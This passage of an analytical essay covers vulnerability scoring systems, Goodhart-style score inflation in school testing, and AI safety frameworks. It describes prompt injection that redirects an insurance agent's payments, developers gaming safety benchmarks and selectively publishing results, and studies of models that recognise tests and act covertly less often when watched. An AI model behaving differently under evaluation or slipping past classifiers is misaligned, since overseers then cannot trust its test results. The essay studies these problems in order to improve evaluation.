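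Version 4.0 partly answers the objection by replacing the formula, which multiplied constants, with a ranking based on expert comparisons. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare combinations that represented them. It used the comparisons to rank the groups and decide where low, medium, high and critical begin. A calculator now looks up the score for a flaw's group and adjusts it slightly for the flaw's position within the group. The result still looks like a measurement, but a score of 8.0 still doesn't mean that a flaw is twice as severe as one scored 4.0.

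Coarse grades can mislead even when nobody does arithmetic on them. Many companies use a risk matrix, a table that combines a grade for likelihood with a grade for damage. Suppose likelihoods above 50% and losses above €50,000 count as high. A 45% chance of losing €45,000 is then low on both grades, so it gets a low rating. A 55% chance of losing €5,000 gets a medium rating because its likelihood is high. But the expected loss is about €20,000 in the first case and under €3,000 in the second.

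Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals come from the design of these tables and not just from careless grading. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%. Matrices do worst when more likely events tend to be less severe, and Cox warned that decisions based on them can then be worse than random. CVSS isn't quite a risk matrix, because its exploitability questions concern how easy an attack is, not how likely, but it also turns wide ranges into two to four grades. The decision rules that its critics prefer do the same, so Cox's argument doesn't clearly favour either side.

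### Two analysts, two scores

A formula gives everyone the same score only if everyone answers its questions the same way. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. The users often disagreed about the attack vector, the need for user interaction and the scope, even for some of the most widespread weaknesses. Experience made less difference than the wording of the questions. About 30% of the users had never read the CVSS documentation, and a typical assessment took about five minutes.

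Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave at least one a different severity rating. That figure counts people rather than ratings, which makes it sound worse than it is. The main survey gave each person four flaws, so if every rating were equally and independently likely to change, a chance of about one in four would be enough to produce 68%. That is still high for a score that can set a legal deadline. A single answer can change the severity rating. If an analyst decides that a user has to open a file before the attack works, the 9.8 in the first example becomes 8.8, and the flaw drops from critical to high.

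In the same study, 85% of users called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. These answers are compatible because a rough score may be good enough to begin a discussion or to separate obviously dangerous flaws from trivial ones. The score becomes a problem when software or a contract triggers action based on it before any discussion.

The team behind curl, a free data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, doesn't publish CVSS scores. *CVSS is dead to us*, a January 2025 blog post by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, explains that the team can't know how all those copies are used and trusts its own knowledge of the code more than a calculator. The team rated a flaw found in late 2024 as low severity because an attack would need an unusual set of circumstances. CISA, which adds missing scores to the public record, gave the flaw 9.1 out of 10, and news sites began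 to report a critical flaw in curl.

Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or lower, a figure he had managed to get from the calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed the score to 3.4 without giving a reason, which moved the flaw from critical to low. The first score had spread by then, and Stenberg expected some websites to keep repeating it for a long time. He also describes users who delete parts of their operating system to stop a security scanner's alerts, and companies whose contracts require them to address such alerts within a set number of days.

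This is only one case, and Stenberg chose it because it was bad, but it shows why an inconsistent score does more harm once other people's software depends on that score. The curl team still sorts flaws into low, medium, high and critical, and it used those levels to set the rewards it paid to people who reported flaws. It rejected CVSS scores calculated by people who didn't know the product.

### Whose fault is the misuse?

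Defenders of CVSS reply that much of this criticism concerns how people use the score rather than the score itself. Monroe (2019), who worked at Intel and belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, answered Aitel on the same mailing list in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. He argued that the score rates severity, and that judging risk also requires considering how valuable the system is, what protects it and how likely an attack is. If government offices use the score on its own, he wrote, that is "an education issue". FIRST has long given similar advice, and the National Vulnerability Database also warns that the score doesn't measure risk.

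CVSS does let users account for local circumstances. Art Manion, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, complained to TechTarget that the equation was too rigid for safety-critical systems, where a shutdown can injure people and a data leak does less harm. This is true of the base score, which is 7.5 for both a flaw that only shuts a system down and one that only leaks data, if they are equally easy to exploit. But version 3.1 also has an environmental score, which lets the user set how much each kind of loss matters. If a factory marks availability as highly important and confidentiality as unimportant, the shutdown flaw rises to 9.3 and the leak falls to 5.7.

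But these adjustments are optional, and FIRST itself notes that typically only base scores are published. Version 4.0 keeps this arrangement. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for that version uses worst-case values for threats and surroundings until someone supplies the facts. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends supplying them. But that is a lot of work for a company with thousands of open flaws, and a busy team will be tempted to use the score it already has.

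Better education wouldn't help much where the rules require the misuse. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) points out that both the US government and the card industry made using base scores alone "expected practice" in their requirements. A merchant may know that severity isn't risk and still have to fix a flaw scored 4.0 before one scored 3.9. A minor leak that anyone on the internet can trigger scores 5.3 if its attack complexity is rated low, which breaks the card industry's rule, but 3.7 if it is rated high, which passes. Compliance can therefore depend on that one judgement about complexity, regardless of whether any attacker has shown interest in the flaw.

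Monroe is right about what CVSS was meant to do, but "education" puts the responsibility on merchants, who are following instructions. The rule-makers could change those instructions, but they presumably like a fixed number because an auditor can check it without knowing anything about the merchant's business. Any replacement for CVSS would face the same pressure to provide a fixed number.

### A tree that ends in an action

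Spring and colleagues proposed such a replacement, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions in words. Each answer determines the next question, and the last one determines the action. For an organisation that uses the affected software, the possible actions are to defer the repair, schedule it for the next regular update, do it before then ("out-of-cycle"), or act immediately. The company that makes the software has its own tree because it has different decisions to make.

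One of their examples is a flaw in certain Medtronic insulin pumps. An attacker who records the signal from a pump's remote control can replay it and make the pump deliver insulin. The flaw has a CVSS base score of 5.3, which is medium. Spring and colleagues put it through the first version of their tree from the point of view of an imaginary hospital that gives these pumps to patients:

1. Has anyone exploited the flaw? The analyst finds no reports of attacks, but recording and replaying a signal is a standard technique. The answer is "proof of concept", the middle of three options.
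2. How exposed is the pump? An attacker would nearly always have to be close to the patient, so the exposure is "small".
3. What would an attack do to the hospital's work? One essential function would fail, because the hospital has to provide devices that don't harm patients. Surgery and emergency care would carry on.
4. What would it do to people's safety? A severe overdose can kill within hours, but emergency treatment could plausibly prevent the death. The answer is "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic".

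The tree then gives "out-of-cycle", and the hospital should fix the pumps ahead of its normal updates. No question about death appears in the CVSS base score. In a small trial of the method, the order of urgency often differed from the order of the scores:

| Flaw | CVSS base score | SSVC action for the organisation using the product |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications | 10.0 | Out-of-cycle |
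| Sage XRT Treasury, a finance program | 8.8 | Scheduled |
| Medtronic insulin pump | 5.3 | Out-of-cycle |
| MySQL Server, a database | 4.9 | Scheduled |

The difference doesn't prove that SSVC is better. Attackers were already exploiting the Struts flaw in March 2017, and later that year the credit agency Equifax disclosed that attackers had used it to steal the data of more than 140 million people. Some security managers would want a stronger response to the Struts flaw than to a pump flaw that nobody was known to have exploited. But the trial used invented organisations, and another organisation could get a different action for the same flaw.

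Analysts also disagree when they use decision trees. In the trial, six people rated nine flaws, and Spring and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for whether anyone had exploited a flaw, but only 0.12 for safety and about 0.30 for the final result for users of the software. Five of the six raters had written the method, so outsiders might well have agreed even less. The team made about ten changes afterwards but didn't repeat the test.

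The pump example shows where some of the disagreement came from. The scenario left out how closely the hospital monitored its patients, so Spring and colleagues had to assume the monitoring was adequate. With poor monitoring, the answer might have been "catastrophic". A formula wouldn't have supplied the missing fact either, but the tree makes the gap visible, because two analysts who reach different actions can find the question they answered differently and ask the hospital about it. They could compare their eight CVSS answers in a similar way, but none of those answers is about patients.

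Spring and colleagues also argue that a score near a boundary creates false precision. They say the accepted deviation of 0.5 means that an 8.9 is really 60% high and 40% critical. This argument misreads the deviation. Mell and colleagues explain that 0.5 is the furthest any hand-graded flaw fell outside its intended band, not a margin of error around every score.

CISA adopted its own version of SSVC in 2022. None of the evidence here shows that organisations using decision trees suffer fewer break-ins than those using scores, which is what a security manager would most like to know. Spring and colleagues acknowledged this and called their trees hypotheses that needed testing.

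### Forecasting attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, still gives each published flaw a number, but the number is the estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. Since a probability of 10% is twice 5%, the objection to arithmetic on grades doesn't apply. People can also check the forecasts by seeing whether about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% chance are exploited in that time.

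FIRST compared two policies on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023, of which attackers exploited around 3,900 in the following 30 days. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 82% of the exploited flaws, but it would have needed to fix 57% of all flaws, and only about 4% of its repairs would have been for exploited ones. A team that fixed every flaw with an EPSS forecast of at least 10% would have fixed 63% of the exploited flaws by repairing fewer than 3% of all flaws, and about 65% of its repairs would have been for exploited ones.

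That saves a great deal of work for a team that can't fix everything, but more than a third of the exploited flaws fell below the 10% line. The comparison also counts only detected attacks, so it may miss a quiet attack on a single hospital. In 2021, Spring and colleagues criticized EPSS for relying on machine learning and one company's private data, which kept users from finding out why a flaw had received its forecast.

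An EPSS forecast also leaves out the damage an exploit would cause. The insulin pump flaw might have a very low chance of exploitation and still deserve a quick repair. Spring and colleagues suggest using a high EPSS forecast as one answer in their decision tree, in place of evidence that attacks have already begun. This seems sensible, since it uses the forecast only to judge how likely exploitation is and leaves the consequences to people who know the organisation.

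Such a forecast would be harder to build for AI agents. EPSS is trained on years of recorded attacks on many thousands of software flaws with CVE numbers. Prompt injections have no comparable record yet, and an attacker can reword one in seconds.

### A score for flaws in AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has been extending CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.5 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a draft from 2025, uses this formula:

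AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) / 2 × ThM

An analyst gives each of ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tool use and memory, a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. AARS, the agentic AI risk score, is the sum of these values. ThM, the threat multiplier, reduces the score if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

The formula can lower a flaw's score because the flaw is in an autonomous agent. In the insurer's claims agent, for example, a fraudster with no account can send an invoice whose hidden text redirects a payment. If an analyst counts this as a high loss of integrity and nothing else, the base score is 7.5. If the agent's ten features add up to 6 and the threat multiplier is 1, the final score is (7.5 + 6) / 2 = 6.75, which moves the flaw from high to medium on the CVSS scale. The score falls whenever the features add up to less than the base score. A flaw with a base score of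 9.8 in an agent with a feature score of 4 would fall to 6.9.

The objection to ordinal arithmetic applies fully here. Giving an agent some memory adds half a point, and so does giving it some autonomy, though autonomy may matter far more when the agent can pay out money. Features can also overlap. An agent that makes its own plans will usually be fairly autonomous, so the analyst may count much the same thing twice. Analysts can also disagree about how to answer the ten additional questions.

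AIVSS also inherits an ambiguity in how CVSS rates attack complexity. Complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. In the insurer's test, the attacks through attached documents worked in 12 of 100 runs. One analyst could reasonably rate the complexity high, because the fraudster can't control how the model responds, which gives a base score of 5.9. Another could rate it low, because sending more invoices costs almost nothing, which gives a base score of 7.5.

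With a decision rule in the spirit of SSVC, the insurer's analysts would instead ask whether the agent can pay a new account without a person's approval, whether anybody has made the attack work, and whether staff can recover the money. If the answers are yes, yes and no, the rule might require human approval for every new payee until the team has a better defence. The insurer would have to write and defend that rule itself. Its analysts might still disagree about whether the money was recoverable, but the finance department can look that up.

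Scores and rules of this kind don't help with a flaw that nobody has found. FIRST instructs analysts to assume that the attacker has already located the flaw, SSVC begins once a security team knows about one, and EPSS covers only published flaws. A merchant whose software nobody has examined has no known flaws to score, so it can meet the 4.0 limit as easily as one that has had experts try to break its software for years. The insurer's agent would get no severity score for instructions hidden in photographs of damaged cars, because the team never tested that attack.

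## The case that rewarded scores stop measuring: evidence from school testing

A merchant who must keep every known flaw below 4.0 has little reason to pay anyone to look for more. The rule changes what the merchant does, so a clean record means less than it did before, even if each score is accurate. Researchers have studied this problem closely in American schools, where officials attached more and more rewards and penalties to test results during the 1980s and 1990s.

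### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Where that share mattered to a police department, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, quite possibly including some he hadn't committed. This made the statistic less accurate and the sentencing of burglars less fair.

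Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a narrower point in a half-joking footnote in 1975. As worded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), it says that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart had estimated how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank relied on it to argue for dropping its direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years it had broken down, without anyone having to cheat. Goodhart attributed this largely to the new policy, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest.

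Goodhart's law concerns a relationship that stops holding once somebody relies on it for control. Applied to schools, it predicts that test scores will become a worse guide to what pupils know. Campbell's law also predicts that the teaching will suffer. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is neither man's wording, and FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* attributes it to Strathern (1997). That wording is also too strong, since a rewarded measure can get worse without becoming useless. Researchers have to find out case by case how much worse it gets.

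### When a reward moves effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a reward can do harm even when everyone is honest. In their example, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and qualities like curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't. She teaches some of both without a bonus because she enjoys teaching, up to a point. Her employer then offers to pay her for test results.

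An invented case shows what happens next. Let t₁ be her effort on tested skills, t₂ her effort on untested ones, and a the bonus for each unit of tested effort. Suppose the effort costs her

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c × t₁ × t₂ − k × (t₁ + t₂)

where k reflects how much she enjoys teaching and c describes how the two tasks affect each other. If c is positive, more work on one makes the other harder to fit in. She chooses the efforts that make her bonus minus her cost as large as possible, which gives two conditions:

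t₁ + c × t₂ = k + a

t₂ + c × t₁ = k

With c = 0.5 and k = 15, she puts 10 units into each task when there is no bonus. With c = −0.5 and k = 5, she also starts at 10 and 10, but now the tasks help each other, perhaps because pupils who calculate fluently are easier to teach problem-solving. A bonus of 3 has these effects:

| Situation | Tested effort | Untested effort |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 10 |
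| Bonus, tasks compete (c = 0.5) | 14 | 8 |
| Bonus, tasks help each other (c = −0.5) | 14 | 12 |

When the tasks compete, pupils gain four units of tested teaching but lose two of untested teaching, so they end up worse off if an untested unit is worth more than twice a tested one. When the tasks help each other, pupils gain more of both kinds of teaching. Tested effort rises from 10 to 14 in both cases, so an official who saw only the test results couldn't tell which case applied.

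Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a case in which the teacher cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it. Any bonus for test results then draws all her effort to the tested skills. If the untested skills are essential, her employer does best to pay a fixed salary, even if the test measures the tested skills perfectly. Another solution is to have different people teach the tested and untested skills, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other.

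### Retesting the pupils

Score inflation occurs when a score rises more than the quality it is meant to measure. It is hard to detect in real schools from the rewarded test alone, so researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same skills that nobody prepared for. If pupils have learned more maths, they should do better on both tests.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district that switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another after 1986. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which express a pupil's level in school years and months. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986, 3.7 on the new test in 1987, and 4.3 by 1990. Part of the initial drop came from tougher national norms. The recovery could have meant either that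 pupils were learning more maths or that schools had got used to the new test.

In 1990 Koretz and colleagues gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 level. With updated norms, the median was 3.7, about six months below the median on the new test. The old test could now serve as an audit because teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it.

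Pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check this, the team gave some of them another version of the district's current test, also without consequences, and the scores came within a month of the official ones. Practice from the first sitting could have masked a small loss of effort, but probably not a six-month gap. The team also wrote a test with open-ended questions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the team first used pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the new test were equivalent to which scores on the district's test. After that adjustment, the district's pupils still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on the new test.

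The reading results were less consistent. In 1990 the median school did about as well in reading on the old test as on the new one. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and objects that Koretz and colleagues identified neither the district nor the tests. That is a fair complaint, because nobody outside the team can repeat the study. But the team had a reason for secrecy, since another district had pulled out weeks before the testing, fearing the political consequences if anyone recognised it.

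### Texas and Chicago

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's looked much the same. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on this test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils and has no consequences for their schools.

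Gains here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders gained 0.31 in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on the national one. Black and Hispanic fourth graders gained more on the state test, as much as 0.49, but pupils of colour gained 0.15 on the national test. The gap between white and minority pupils had slightly widened on the national test, although officials credited the programme with closing it.

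Texas's results on its state maths test probably combined real learning with some inflation. Its fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 in maths on the national test from 1992 to 1996, well above the gains in the country as a whole, but their gains on the state test were larger still. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, had recently praised Texas for its national results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent contradiction. That team had compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, and a state can do well on that comparison and still have inflated scores on its own test.

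Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do fairly well on an open-ended maths test too, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between school averages on the two tests was only 0.02, so a school's state result was almost no help in predicting its result on the other test. School averages on the three added tests correlated strongly with one another. The 20 schools weren't representative of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. If the pattern is real, it matters for league tables, which compare school averages. A test can still separate strong from weak pupils after it has stopped separating strong from weak schools, perhaps because some schools drill for it much more than others.

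From 1996–97, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and staff could lose their jobs if the school didn't improve. Pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score or go to summer school, and those who failed again usually repeated the year. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002, working paper; journal version 2005) found that scores on the city's test then rose sharply, faster than earlier trends predicted and faster than in other large Midwestern cities. Scores rose most at the weakest schools, which were most at risk of probation.

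Scores on a state test with lower stakes did not rise comparably. Jacob looked at individual questions to find out why. In maths, pupils had improved most at computation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasised, and little or not at all at estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. In reading, they had improved most on the last questions, which suggests that they kept trying for longer. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often didn't count. Scores in science and social studies rose more slowly than those in reading and maths.

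Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago. They searched the city's records for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils gave the same unlikely strings of answers. They estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating increased after the city raised the stakes, but Jacob reports that the additional cheating could explain only a tiny part of the rise in scores.

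Jacob also co-wrote some of the best evidence that test-based accountability can produce real gains. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), he and Thomas Dee studied the 2002 federal law that required every state to test pupils and hold schools to account. The law changed less in states that already did this, so Dee and Jacob used those states as a comparison group. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' maths scores on the national test by about 0.23 standard deviations. They found some improvement in eighth-grade maths and none in reading. Teachers had little reason to drill for the national test, so the maths gain is hard to dismiss as score inflation.

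### Learning, narrowing and cheating

These studies describe three ways to respond to a rewarded test, which leave different traces:

| What the school does | Rewarded test | Audit test | Untested skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the subject better | Rises | Rises | May rise |
| Narrows its teaching to what the test contains | Rises | Rises less, or not at all | May fall |
| Cheats | Rises | Stays the same | Stay the same |

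Narrowing can still have some value. Chicago's pupils apparently got better at computation, and Jacob leaves readers to judge how much that is worth compared with other skills the pupils might have learned. But a parent would be wrong to take a higher maths score as a sign of better maths in general.

A simple way to estimate inflation is to subtract the gain on the audit test from the gain on the rewarded test. White fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state test and 0.13 on the national test, so 0.18, more than half the state gain, didn't carry over. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the two tests match. If Texas schools taught something valuable that the national test left out, the subtraction would wrongly count it as inflation. The method also can't separate narrowing from cheating, so Jacob had to look at individual questions and answer patterns.

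### Known prompts and chosen results

An AI developer who wants a lower attack success rate has much the same options as a school. It can train its model to treat text in documents as information, not instructions, which should help even against attacks not yet written. It can build a filter that recognises the phrases in a published test set. Or it can train on the test prompts themselves and report the result as if the model had not been trained on them. If a vendor obtained the insurer's 60 planted texts, a filter for those texts could cut the 4% to zero by the next test, and the insurer would need 60 new texts to find out whether anything else had changed.

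Developers have the opportunity to game safety benchmarks. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks, typically with prompts fixed in advance. Yu and colleagues argue that fixed metrics are prone to gaming, citing both Goodhart and Campbell. They also warn that as models are trained on more of the internet, their training data may include test items that were meant to be new to them, which can inflate scores without anyone intending it. These are reasons to expect inflated scores, but they don't show how large the inflation is.

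The best models' high scores on tests such as HarmBench and XSTest could reflect better safeguards, familiarity with the prompts, or both. New prompts would help separate these explanations only if they were about as hard as the old ones. To check this, testers could borrow a method from Koretz and colleagues and calibrate both sets on models released before the old prompts were public. NIST's agent test isn't an audit in this sense, because its new attacks were tailored to one model and may have been harder to resist for reasons unrelated to tuning.

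A developer can also improve its score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Chatbot Arena measures what users like, but the same trick would work on a safety test. Suppose 27 versions of an agent all have a true attack success rate of 8%, and a developer tests each with 300 independent attacks. Each version would have less than a 2% chance of scoring below the insurer's 5% limit by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 36%. The developer could then truthfully publish that version's score, and a buyer who didn't know about the other 26 would have no reason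 to doubt it.

### Models that recognise a test

Pupils know when they are sitting an exam, and some AI models can often tell when they are being tested, even without being told. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at this.

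Recognising a test does no harm unless the model also behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that models sometimes do. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The team therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

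An ordinary audit test can miss this problem. If a model can distinguish both the familiar test and the audit from ordinary use, it can behave well on both, and the subtraction that revealed score inflation in Texas would show none. To detect the problem, an audit has to be new and look like ordinary use.

Another option is to hide what the test is about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers rejected it. If the testers had been told that the study was a test of vigilance, they would probably have looked more careful than they are.

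### A defence that worked on unseen attacks

That study formed part of Anthropic's case for auto mode, in which a model called a classifier checks the coding agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The same announcement contains the clearest counterexample here to the worry that developers only learn to pass the test. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones the classifier missed. It then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations.

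Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and which rules apply to the data, rather than teaching it to spot those particular attacks. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

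The 2% matters more than it seems to because it applies to a much larger group. Suppose the old classifier missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks. If the new one caught half of those but missed 2% of the other 88, it would miss about eight. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% for the shared and unseen attacks together. It doesn't give separate rates for the two sets, so outsiders can't do the subtraction that Klein's figures allow and see how much better the classifier did on the attacks Anthropic had studied.

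Even so, the improvement on unseen attacks is what an audit should find when a developer has fixed a weakness and not just learned the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, work on the shared attacks seems to have helped with the unseen ones. If a classifier has the information that a repository is public, it can flag any attempt to put secrets there, whatever the wording. The evidence is limited because the same organisation produced both sets of attacks within two weeks, so the unseen ones may have resembled the shared ones, and because Anthropic published the result to support a product decision. Anthropic also cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. In a separate test, none of 720 injected attacks succeeded, but that doesn't show whether the hardening helped because the test didn't compare the classifier before and after.

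### Where schools are a poor guide

An AI model is in some ways easier to audit than a school. Koretz and colleagues could not give the new test to the third graders of 1986. An AI developer can keep the old version of a model, run the old and new versions on the same familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and repeat each test as often as the budget allows. This avoids the changes in pupil population that complicate every comparison between school years.

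Keeping the audit questions secret is harder, because an auditor testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers normally has to send the questions there, and the developer may be able to study them. An audit also loses its value if buyers start to reward high scores on it, because developers will then prepare for it as they did for the original test. A figure for how much a test covered could lose its value in the same way. The old test in Koretz's district became useful as an audit only after the district had stopped using it to judge schools. An AI tester who wants both a public ranking and a reliable audit will probably need a separate set of attacks for each.

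The trade-off between tasks may also differ between teaching and AI models. A teacher's time is limited, so drilling for one test leaves less time for other work. But one change to a model can protect against many attacks, as the extra information apparently did for Anthropic's classifier. The same change can also make the model refuse more harmless requests, which a test made up only of attacks would not measure.

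The largest difference is that nobody tries to exploit what pupils haven't learned. If a school neglects estimation, its pupils will be somewhat worse at maths and will occasionally need the skill they lack. An AI agent's attackers can look for whatever its developer neglected and use only that. If the insurer rewards its vendor for better results on emails, attached documents and web pages, and the vendor does nothing about photographs, a fraudster can send photographs every time.

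## The case for written judgement: how AI companies' safety frameworks use grades

Suppose the insurer's security team had to explain in writing why its claims agent was safe to release. It would have to list the ways a fraudster could reach the agent, describe what stops each one and give evidence that the defence works. In writing that list, the team would have a fair chance of remembering the photographs. If it still had no time to test them, the manager would at least learn that they were untested. The list might still omit the notes from earlier calls, which nobody thought of.

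The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on safeguards and release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. The early frameworks relied heavily on grades, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved much of the decision into written reports.

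### OpenAI's first scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning how far a model can act and sustain itself without people. OpenAI would use written definitions to grade each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. For example, a model was a medium cyber risk if it let attackers do key tasks more than twice as fast, and a high risk if it could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI called these boundaries speculative.

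OpenAI graded each model twice in every category, once without its safeguards and once with them. For the grade without safeguards, testers did their best to bring out dangerous abilities, using tailored prompts and specially trained versions of the model. OpenAI would deploy a model only if all its grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and would develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

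The framework included a template of the scorecard, with made-up grades:

| Risk category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN weapons | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

Any one category could block a release, however harmless the model was in the others. OpenAI chose this rule because a model's abilities don't all grow at the same pace. The overall grade was in effect the maximum instead of an average, so nobody had to do arithmetic on an ordinal scale. OpenAI's August 2024 scorecard for GPT-4o rated persuasion medium and the other three categories low. The model was therefore medium overall, and OpenAI could release it.

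The last row of the template is for unknown risks. OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for new ones. But it had no definitions for grading a risk it hadn't identified, so "low" in that row could only mean that nobody had found one yet. For example, a model that quietly corrupted the training of its successors wouldn't have fitted any of the definitions in the other four rows, and OpenAI would have had to write new ones before it could grade the danger.

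Even the four defined categories left a lot to judgement. In the template, the persuasion grade falls from medium to low because safeguards make the model only as persuasive as a low-quality article, and somebody has to judge how persuasive that is. A Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leaders, would review the evidence. The leaders could also decide without the group, although the board could overrule them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but warned that it depended on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

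### Two thresholds and two reports

OpenAI dropped the grades "low" and "medium" from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because they had played no practical part in its work. It kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly add to existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up a new kind of route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

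The more important change concerned the safeguards. In 2023 good safeguards lowered a model's grade. Under the second version, the rating describes only what the model can do, and OpenAI has to argue separately that its safeguards are good enough:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that indicates that the model may have reached a threshold.
2. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.
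3. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a closer study, such as tests by human experts.
4. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains.
5. The group recommends release, more testing or better safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

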